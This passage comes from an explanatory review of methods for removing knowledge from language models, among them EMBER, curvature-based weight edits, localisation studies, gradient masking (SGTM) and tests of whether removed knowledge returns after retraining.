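The columns $z_i$ of $Z$ are the features, 100 for Gemma and 200 for Llama. The entry $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the embedding of token $t$. EMBER alternates between finding the best $Z$ for the current $Y$ and the best $Y$ for the current $Z$. Each time it updates $Y$, it keeps only the largest 1% of entries for each feature and sets the rest to zero, so each feature is present in only a small group of tokens.

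To find the features for the concept, EMBER compares two groups of tokens. $T_C$ contains those that appear only in the concept sentences, and $T_N$ those that appear only in the unrelated ones:

$$\rho_i=\frac{\frac{1}{|T_C|}\sum_{t\in T_C}|Y_{i,t}|}{\frac{1}{|T_N|}\sum_{t\in T_N}|Y_{i,t}|}$$

The method keeps features with a ratio above 2. A language model then describes what each feature's tokens have in common, without being told the concept, and judges in a separate step whether the description fits the concept. The concept is withheld at first because a model that had been told it might connect "wizard" or "magic" with Harry Potter even if the feature wasn't specific to the books. Only one to seven features per concept pass these checks.

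Finally, EMBER subtracts the chosen features $F_C$ from the embeddings of tokens in $T_C$ that contain them:

$$e_t\leftarrow e_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F_C}Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

Unlike PISCES, this edit doesn't change the part of the vector that the features don't explain. With $\delta=1$, it removes only the concept's part. But the researchers tried strengths of up to 200, and in both models removal improved rapidly as the strength increased to about 50. If the embedding of "wand" contains one unit of a Harry Potter feature, editing it with $\delta=50$ leaves −49 units, so it points strongly away from the concept.

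A control experiment suggests that this overshoot matters. Llama correctly answered 84.4% of the multiple-choice questions about the concept before any edit and 45.8% after EMBER. Replacing the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding lowered the score only to 69.6%, even though this deletes everything that distinguishes those tokens, including any information about the concept. EMBER's extra effect must therefore come from something other than missing information in the embeddings, most likely the push in the opposite direction. Random noise lowered the score only to 76.9%, so the direction of the push matters.

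SAEs worked poorly on embeddings. An SAE learns from a huge, varied supply of activations, but an embedding table holds only one fixed vector for each token. A published SAE applied to Gemma's embeddings gave usable features for only four of eight concepts. For Harry Potter, it found general themes such as magic and witchcraft, while the factorisation found a group of names including "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore". New SAEs trained on the embeddings found more concepts, but removal was still much weaker than with EMBER.

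### Combining edits to embeddings and MLP layers

EMBER can be added to any method that edits MLP layers. The paper also introduces a factorisation method for those layers, called SNMF (semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation). SNMF factorises the neurons' activations, so each feature $z_i$ identifies a small group of neurons that tend to work together. Multiplying $z_i$ by the MLP's input and output weights gives one direction that the group reads from and one that it writes to. If $f$ is the second direction, scaled to length one, the edit to the output matrix is

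$$W_{\text{out}}\leftarrow W_{\text{out}}-\delta\,(W_{\text{out}}f)f^{\top}$$

Here each row of $W_{\text{out}}$ is one neuron's output vector, and SNMF edits only the rows in the group. It edits the input weights in the same way along the first direction. A component of size $c$ becomes $(1-\delta)c$, so $\delta=1$ removes it, as an ordinary projection does, while $\delta=4$ reverses it and makes it three times as large. The researchers tried $\delta$ values of 1, 4, 7 and 10.

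The table gives average results for 18 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. All scores come from four-option multiple-choice questions and, unlike the PISCES results above, are plain percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Target concept | Target after relearning | Similar subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 84.4 | – | 92.4 | 65.0 |
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 78.0 | 62.2 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 81.6 | 62.0 |
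| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 76.6 | 59.3 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 76.4 | 60.4 |

RMU initially reduced accuracy to 22.8%, about what guessing would give, but relearning raised it to 70%. SNMF with EMBER started slightly higher and rose only to 35%, ten points above guessing, but it lost 16 points on similar subjects.

The advantage was smaller in Gemma. After relearning, accuracy was 56% with RMU and 55% with CRISP, and adding EMBER lowered these to 47% and 42%. SNMF with EMBER reached about 44%, no better than CRISP with EMBER.

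This is the best evidence so far that an edit can make knowledge hard to relearn, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The training run passes over the related text only twice, with small steps. If an edit has moved an embedding far from its original position, this may be too short to bring it back, even if the later layers still hold everything needed to answer. An attacker could also repair the embeddings directly. Gemma uses the same table for reading and predicting tokens, and EMBER edits only the copy used for reading, so copying the intact table back would undo EMBER's part of the edit. This wouldn't work on Llama, which has two separate tables. EMBER also edits only English tokens, so questions in other languages may not use the edited embeddings.

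Side effects on ordinary words were limited. EMBER changed at most 174 tokens in Llama, about 0.14% of the vocabulary. After Harry Potter was removed, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry, although it didn't recognise the question "Who is the main character in Harry Potter?". The effects were larger on words more closely tied to a concept. After Valentine's Day was removed, Llama could describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film. Methods that don't change the embeddings showed the same pattern.

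### Sorting weights by curvature

PISCES and EMBER look for directions that match a concept. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts directions by how widely the model uses them. Its authors work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

They measure this by the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the model's errors grow when its weights move slightly in a given direction. Earlier research had found that the loss curves sharply around a memorised example, because a small change to the weights is enough to break exact recall. Merullo and colleagues point out that memorisation shows up as low curvature when the curvature is averaged over many texts. If each of 1,000 memorised passages has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and zero along the others', the average along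 each of these directions is 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of only 2 for each, has an average of 2, which is 20 times as high. The directions to search for memorised text are therefore those with low average curvature.

Computing the curvature directly is impossible for large models, since a matrix with 10 million weights would need a table of 100 trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). For one token, let $a$ be the vector that enters the weight matrix $W$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of $W$. K-FAC averages over many tokens to get two much smaller matrices:

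$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}],\qquad F\approx G\otimes A$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, used in place of the curvature. The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of $G$ multiplies every entry of $A$. The approximation treats $a$ and $g$ as unrelated.

Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$ with eigenvalues $\alpha_j$, and let $u_i$ be those of $G$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Then $W$ is a sum of rank-one pieces:

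$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j$$

The curvature along piece $(i,j)$ is $\lambda_i\alpha_j$. It is large if activations often have a large component along $v_j$ and the loss is sensitive to the output along $u_i$. The edit ranks the pieces by this product, keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share $\rho$ of the total, and drops the rest:

$$W'=\sum_{(i,j)\in S}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top},\qquad \sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lambda_i\alpha_j\ \ge\ \rho\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\alpha_j$$

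Take the toy layer from the first section, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and suppose that the eigenvectors lie along the axes. Let $\lambda=(4,1)$ and $\alpha=(3,1)$. The four products are

$$\begin{pmatrix}12&4\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and add up to 20. With $\rho=0.75$, the edit keeps the pieces with products 12 and 4, which make up 80% of the total, and $W'$ has rows (3, 1) and (0, 0). It deletes the weight 2 and keeps a weight of 1, because the size of a weight plays no part in the ranking.

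### Less recitation

Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data. They estimated $A$ and $G$ from about 20 million tokens of ordinary text, then edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature.

They compared the result with BalancedSubnet and with a plain SVD edit that drops the smallest singular directions in one layer. BalancedSubnet trained on 500 memorised passages. The first column gives results for 500 other passages from the same source, and the second for famous historical quotations, which none of the methods had used.

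| Version of OLMo 2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Plain SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

BalancedSubnet blocked the kind of passage it had trained on, but much of this effect didn't carry over to quotations. The edited model also tended to write "measure measure measure" in place of the recited text. The curvature edit reduced both kinds of recitation, and the model's output was usually readable. The edit still relied on some examples, however, because Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to decide which layers to edit.

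Plain SVD did almost as well, so ranking directions by curvature added little in this model. Most of the benefit came from dropping minor directions of either kind. Curvature ranking mattered more in the smaller OLMo 2 1B, which recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after plain SVD.

The directions only partly separate memorised text from other text. In layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to ordinary text, and the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. This modest difference can still have a large effect on recitation, because the model has to get 48 tokens in a row exactly right.

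A vision experiment supports the theory more clearly. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with wrong labels on 10% of its training pictures, which it could reproduce only by memorising them. The edit cut the share of wrong labels that the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The edited model gave the true label for 66.5% of these pictures, up from 10.5%, so it had kept a general ability to recognise objects despite memorising the wrong labels. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

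### Losing arithmetic and keeping logic

In the language model, the edit also weakened abilities it was not meant to remove. Unlike open-book questions, closed-book questions don't come with a text that contains the answer, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

| Type of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
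| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

BalancedSubnet preserved facts and arithmetic much better than the curvature edit. On TriviaQA, a closed-book quiz, the score fell from 78.0% to 76.6% with BalancedSubnet and to 64.8% with the curvature edit. On the word problems of GSM8K, it fell from 67.5% to 61.0% with BalancedSubnet and to 44.7% with the curvature edit. The two methods leave the model with similar perplexity, but a developer who needs a model that can calculate would prefer BalancedSubnet.

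The damage to mathematics seems to lie mainly in the calculations. In a GSM8K problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model gave the same reasoning as the original model, word for word, and correctly worked out 80 and 160 sheep for two of the cities. It then wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 = 220, instead of 260. On a hard exam, its mathematics score fell by a third while its computer science score stayed the same. In a set of reasoning puzzles, the largest losses were in multi-step arithmetic and counting objects.

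Logical reasoning survived, but the evidence that it improved is weak. The largest gain on those puzzles was from 76.4% to 81.2% on true-or-false expressions, or about 12 questions out of 250. Merullo and colleagues print one of these questions as an example of better reasoning. The edited model makes the same mistake there as the original model, evaluating "False or not (True)" as true, and reaches the right answer only because a second mistake cancels the first.

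Researchers don't yet know why arithmetic depends on directions of low curvature. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it uses for few other texts. Merullo and colleagues say their results don't settle which explanation is right. The edit would do the same damage in either case, because it removes directions based only on how much the model uses them across ordinary text.

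The null-space edits in the previous section may have a similar problem. If the matrices AlphaEdit changes resemble those in OLMo, some input directions that look unused may already hold rare facts.

### Why the edit can't target a chosen fact

The curvature edit doesn't use a forget set. $A$ and $G$ come from general text, so a developer can choose how much to remove but can't target a particular person, book or skill. Whether the edit removes a piece of knowledge depends on how widely the model uses the directions that knowledge relies on. Accuracy on factual relations that are common in training text, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies, which are much rarer, fell by 78%.

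Some well-known passages survive the edit under the same rule. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, the edited OLMo 2 7B inserted "London" after "Privet Drive" and then continued in the original wording. It also continued the preamble to the United States Constitution without a mistake. The edit could therefore fail to remove a famous novel for a publisher, and it would still make the model noticeably worse at arithmetic.

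Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect some to return with further training. Their edit might suit a developer who wants a model to recite less overall and can give it a calculator and a search engine. It would be the wrong tool for deleting one person's phone number, because the developer couldn't aim the edit at that number or prevent it from affecting other people's numbers.

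## Is the knowledge stored where the edit is made?

Unlike the curvature edit, methods that aim at a chosen target, from neuron pruning to null-space edits, assume that some weights or directions carry the target and little else. If the chosen weights carry only part of the target, the rest stays in the model, and if they also have other functions, the edit damages those functions. Researchers who use these methods also tend to assume that an edit works best where the knowledge is stored, but this assumption, the easiest to test, has mostly failed.

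### Tracing a fact and then editing it

Meng and colleagues chose the layers for ROME with a method called causal tracing, which looks for the activations that carry a fact. In one example, a model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy prompt again, but at a few neighbouring layers they put back the activations from the clean run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

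$$T=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the restored activations bring "Seattle" back to 0.462, then $T$ is 0.5.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether this tells us where to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, used ROME to overwrite each one at nine different layers, and measured how far each edit raised the probability $p$ of the new, false answer:

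$$E=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

If edits work best where a fact is stored, edit success $E$ should be high where the tracing effect $T$ is high. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between them was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Edits also worked for many facts that tracing placed well outside the layers ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

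However, ROME's success varies little across most layers, which leaves tracing little to explain. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably lies between the last layer and the rest. The result is more convincing because Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and with other editing goals. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing also hardly helped when the goal was erasure, where the edit only lowers the probability of the true answer.

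Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute, since each layer adds its output to a running total. This is harmless when the goal is to correct a fact, because the model still gives the new answer, but an edit meant to delete a fact may leave the original in place. These experiments measure only the probabilities of the model's answers, so they can't be used to determine whether a fact was deleted or just overridden.

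*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) criticises this kind of tracing for a related reason. Tracing finds the components that matter for the final answer, but some of these may only read out a fact that earlier layers have already looked up. The paper hypothesises that a robust edit should target the MLP layers that look the fact up. Otherwise the fact still reaches the model's activations, and an attacker might find another way to extract it.

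### The right weights against random ones

Perhaps tracing points to the wrong place. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, first compared three localisation methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Each method ranked the MLP output vectors by relevance to the authors to be forgotten. Lee and colleagues then ran NPO on the top 10% and, as a control, on a random 10%.

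The results were scored by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest exactly. A larger area under the curve of forgetting against retention during training means a better trade-off. In OLMo 2 7B, the random vectors scored 0.582 and the best localisation method 0.542. In Llama 3.1 8B, the random vectors also came first, by 0.529 to 0.525, but that difference is within the noise.

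They then removed localisation errors from the question by deciding for themselves where the knowledge would go:

1. They trained a model on the authors to be kept, updating all its weights.
2. They picked a random 10% of the MLP output vectors and trained only these on the authors to be forgotten.
3. They ran unlearning on exactly those vectors, and separately on a different random 10%.

The table gives the area under the curve for four unlearning methods, averaged over five runs. (WGA is a form of gradient ascent.)

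| Method | Llama, right vectors | Llama, other vectors | OLMo, right vectors | OLMo, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

No difference is larger than 0.007, and every p-value is above 0.3. Five runs may be too few to detect a small advantage, but one this small would hardly matter to a developer.

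An edit to an MLP layer can suppress an answer without changing the vector that stores it, because the layer's output is a sum of its neurons' contributions. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 on a question about an invented author, and the first contributes (0, 4), which carries the answer. Setting the first neuron's output vector to zero removes that contribution. Adding (0, −4) to the second neuron's output vector has the same effect on the layer's output, but the first neuron still stores the answer, and anything that undoes the change to the second will bring the answer back.

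Real models seem to have ample capacity to produce the same outputs through edits to different weights. In a further test on Llama, Lee and colleagues trained the chosen vectors to make every MLP layer's output match that of the model that had never seen the authors. Training the other 10% of vectors produced about as close a match as training the right 10%.

None of these measures involves relearning, so the experiment shows only that location hardly matters for changing behaviour, and it may matter more for erasure. The removals also fell far short of TOFU's passing score of 0.05 for forget quality. With 95% of the model's utility preserved, the best average in the controlled experiment was about $10^{-9}$.

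### Planting personal data in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also planted knowledge in known weights, but they tested whether it came back after removal. They continued training models with one billion and seven billion weights on ordinary text mixed with personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They split the people into six groups, and in most of the model, each group's details could update only its own random 5% of the weights. The task was to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

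One way to measure whether an unlearning method changes the right weights is to score each weight by how the method changed it, then calculate the probability that a weight holding data to be forgotten scores higher than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method was SimNPO, a variant of NPO, with 0.515. OracleGrad, a comparison method that runs plain gradient difference but may update only the correct weights, reached 0.915.

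They next fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details and asked up to 200 times for each forgotten email address. Models edited with AlphaEdit or with MemFlex, one of the localisation methods that Lee and colleagues tested, produced many of the addresses again. Models edited with SimNPO produced fewer, and those edited with OracleGrad produced the fewest. So editing the right weights may matter for erasing knowledge even if it doesn't matter for stopping the model from stating it, as the two-neuron example would suggest.

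There is still little evidence for this. OracleGrad and SimNPO resisted the attack equally well on phone and driver's licence numbers. They also use different training objectives, so location may not explain all of the difference on email addresses. A cleaner comparison would run gradient difference on an equally large random set of weights, as Lee and colleagues did with their four methods.

The low scores of existing methods should also be interpreted with care, because the planted data sits in individual weights scattered at random, and a method that edits whole matrices or layers can hardly match such a pattern. However, Boglioni and colleagues also checked AlphaEdit and MemFlex within only the components those methods edit, and found no better precision there. Facts might be easier to find when a model stores them in its own way, but nobody knows where they are stored in that case, and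 checking one localisation method against another only shows whether the two agree.

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) takes a sensible middle position. It treats evidence about where the knowledge is stored as one input when choosing which weights to update, and it allows that choice to change during unlearning.

### Why importance scores struggle

A correctly located fact may still share its weights with other knowledge. A widely accepted explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. A space with 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. The concepts interfere a little, which does not matter much if they rarely occur together. Most neurons then help represent many concepts. On this view, a neuron is a poor unit for understanding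 a model, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, argue that superposition spoils the scores that many methods use to choose weights. A typical score for a weight $\theta_i$ is a ratio of Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability:

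$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[(\partial \log p/\partial\theta_i)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[(\partial \log p/\partial\theta_i)^2\right]}$$

Selective pruning uses a similar ratio of activations. Both methods are meant to find parts of the model that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set, and such parts may not exist.

In a layer with two outputs, an unwanted concept might produce (1, 1) and a concept worth keeping (1, −1). Each output is equally large for both concepts, so any score computed from one output at a time gives a ratio of 1 and no basis for choosing which output to prune. But the two directions are perpendicular, so a projection can remove the first concept without changing the second.

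Xiao and colleagues' method, ReGLU, finds such directions by also looking at how the outputs vary together. It averages $hh^{\top}$ over the output vectors $h$ for each set, which gives $C_f$ and $C_r$, and takes a weighted difference. In the example, with $\beta=0.5$,

$$(1-\beta)C_f-\beta C_r=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}-\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

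The diagonal entries, which compare the outputs one at a time, are zero, so all the useful information is off the diagonal. The leading eigenvector lies along (1, 1), the direction to delete. ReGLU initialises a LoRA matrix from the leading eigenvectors, then trains it to forget, with a penalty on outputs along the main directions of the retain set.

This example has no superposition, since two concepts fit into two dimensions at right angles. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a neuron can have several meanings without superposition. With a third concept in the same two dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular. If they lie 120 degrees apart, projecting one out removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the others. A method like ReGLU can therefore handle concepts that are only misaligned with neurons, but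 it still does some damage when concepts are in superposition.

ReGLU did better than two methods based on Fisher information, though not consistently well. With the better of two training losses on Llama 2 7B, its forget quality was about 0.2 on TOFU's 1% set and 0.08 on the 10% set, which would both pass. It clearly failed on the 5% set, with a score of about $10^{-5}$, and it is odd that the middle-sized set was the hardest. The stronger of the other two methods, FILA, scored about 0.006, $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-7}$ on the 1%, 5% and 10% sets. These scores don't confirm Xiao and colleagues' hypothesis that superposition caused FILA's trouble.

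*GRAIL* (2025) gives more direct evidence that unwanted and wanted knowledge overlap. It lists the 10% of weights with the largest gradients for the material to forget, and does the same for the material to keep. Within one domain, such as private data, up to 61% of the weights on at least one list were on both, compared with about 5% for two random lists. But some weights may have large gradients on almost any text, so the overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the model stores unrelated concepts in the same weights.

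Whatever its cause, entanglement makes removal harder. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varies only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning algorithms fixed. With each algorithm, models that represented concepts more separately lost less of the knowledge worth keeping for the same amount of forgetting.

### Does one role mean one location?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, challenged the belief that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata's essay, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. (A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can have different jobs.) An earlier project had made sense of only 1.7%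 of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata went back to that model and found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

The essay argues that many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts started with one concept and came to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too early. It found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

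Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. He also worries that neurons may do something in combination that nobody would guess from their separate roles.

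Neurons with a single role would help anyone trying to delete a fact, but the fact could still depend on several of them. To say that the Space Needle is in Seattle, a model might use one neuron that responds to towers, another for the American north-west and a third that promotes names of cities. Each would also be used for thousands of other facts, so deleting any of them would damage those facts too. Several neurons could also have nearly the same role, so the others could compensate if one were deleted. Cammarata expects something similar for "deception", which the essay treats as a rough label for many finer parts.

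If Cammarata is right, pruning does damage less because models pack unrelated things together and more because different pieces of knowledge share parts. UNLEARN could not fully separate arithmetic from the word problems of GSM8K, and the two would overlap even in a model where every neuron had a single function. Finer features can't separate two skills that need the same operation. They might help with a narrow target that matches a neuron's role, and Cammarata finds narrower neurons in larger models. But an audit of what neurons respond to doesn't measure what a model loses without them, so someone would have to delete them to find out.

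### Deciding the location during training

Developers can decide where knowledge will be stored before the model learns it, instead of searching for it afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by masking gradients, which determine how each weight changes during training. The mask depends on the training text, so the developer can choose which text updates which part of the network.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every block for the unwanted subject. The treatment of each text then depends on its label. For a model that should lose biology, the rules are:

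| Training text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | used and updated | used but not updated |
| Labelled as something else | set to zero for this text | used and updated |
| Unlabelled | used and updated | used and updated |

Suppose that training on a text about cells would change a reserved weight by 0.3 and an ordinary one by 0.5. If the text is labelled as biology, SGTM changes the reserved weight by 0.3 and leaves the ordinary one as it was. SGTM's second rule trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so that removing them later does little harm. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes whatever knowledge was stored in them.

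The original version of gradient routing blocks gradients at the activations, which also changes the signals to the remaining weights and lets some of the unwanted text update the MLP output matrices. SGTM blocks the gradients at the weights, which Shilov and colleagues found less harmful to other knowledge and better at keeping the unwanted subject in the weights assigned to it.

SGTM is meant for the realistic case in which a developer cannot label all the biology in the training data. With complete labels, the developer could leave the biology out. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text should mostly update them too, even without a mask. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring gradients in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Spanish text mainly updated the reserved weights, and English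 text mainly updated the others.

A fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled to measure how much Spanish would leak into the other weights. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the equivalent of less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked. With data filtering, the model learns from all the text that the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny.

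The more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. SGTM reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each block for biology. Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter dropped articles classified as biology, and the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the SGTM model predicted biology text worse than either filtered model. On the neighbouring subjects it finished between the two, so it kept some knowledge of chemistry and medicine that the strictly filtered model lacked.

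SGTM produces a somewhat weaker model, so it needs about 5% or 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. Both filtered models ended up slightly better than normal on general subjects, because the computation freed by filtering went into training on those subjects.

Shilov and colleagues also retrained the models on biology until they predicted it as well as a model that had never lost that knowledge. This took 350 steps after SGTM, 350 after the strict filter, 325 after the weak filter and 50 after RMU, which edits a finished model. Some of SGTM's resistance may come from its slightly weaker general performance. When the filtered models were stopped early in training to match that performance, SGTM's relearning in the later stages resembled the weak filter's. Even so, by this test, deleting the reserved weights is nearly as effective as never training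 on the subject.

These models are far too small to have dangerous skills worth testing, so the only evidence is how well they predict text. Masked training also works on larger models. Boglioni and colleagues used it to plant the personal data in LACUNA, and their seven-billion-weight model kept most of its general abilities. But their purpose was to build a test for other methods, not to delete the chosen weights. They also started from a model that had already had its main training.

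The method also requires the developer to decide before training which knowledge might need to be removed. A developer can reserve weights for virology, then offer the full model to trusted laboratories and a version without those weights to everybody else, as Shilov and colleagues propose. But the method doesn't help if somebody asks, a year after training, to remove a phone number that the developer didn't label.

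## Can removed knowledge be recovered?

PISCES and EMBER both lost part of their effect when researchers briefly retrained the edited models. If removed knowledge returns after retraining, the edit may have only hidden it, or the retraining may have taught it again. A language model can learn almost anything from enough examples, so we need to rule out relearning before concluding that the edit only hid the knowledge.

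### Pruned concepts in other neurons

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested neuron pruning in this way in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned small models to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The models included DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, compact versions of BERT and GPT-2 with 66 and 82 million weights. They then ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the same task. The F1 scores below combine the share of names a model finds with the share of its marks that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

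| Model and neurons pruned | Original | After pruning | After 2 passes of retraining | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

The concept of a place came back in other neurons. Before pruning, the neurons that ranked highest for place names were most common in DistilBERT's last layer, but after retraining they were most common in layer 4. One neuron that had responded most strongly to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons that already had a similar role are primed to take over, though they warn that the link between a neuron's earlier role and its new one is loose.

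This direct test of a weight edit shows that the rest of a model can learn to do what the deleted neurons did, but not that the pruned model retained any knowledge of places. The retraining used the same 15,000 or so labelled sentences as the original fine-tuning, which took only three passes over them, so a model could relearn the task in two passes without having retained any of it. DistilGPT2 also recovered fully after random pruning. Random pruning had damaged it more than pruning the place-name neurons, so the ranking probably missed many of the neurons it relied on.

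### Recovery or fresh teaching?

In Lo and colleagues' design, the retraining data contained what the test measured. Deeb and Roger's relearning test avoids this problem by retraining the model on different facts from the ones it tests. The retraining can teach the model the format of the questions and undo a general tendency to withhold answers, but it can't supply the tested facts.

Deeb and Roger checked whether the facts they trained on gave clues to the facts they tested. They invented names, gave each a random year of birth, and trained a model that had never seen them on four fifths of the list. The model scored at most 31.2% on the remaining fifth, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so the training taught it almost nothing about the birth years they tested.

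They then applied three training-based methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They measured the result by a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the edited model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Both accuracies are for facts left out of the retraining. For facts that the model had learned in its original training, such as the dates of twentieth-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when removal lowered the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 70%, an edited model that only guesses still has a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% means that about 81% of the knowledge above guessing came back. Retraining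 recovered many of the dates even when RMU was set so high that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

Deeb and Roger got different results for the invented birthdays, which they first taught to a model by fine-tuning and then removed. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though still high for RMU. They suspect that a short fine-tuning stage changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easier to reverse. The same doubt applies to weight edits that researchers tested only on TOFU's invented authors.

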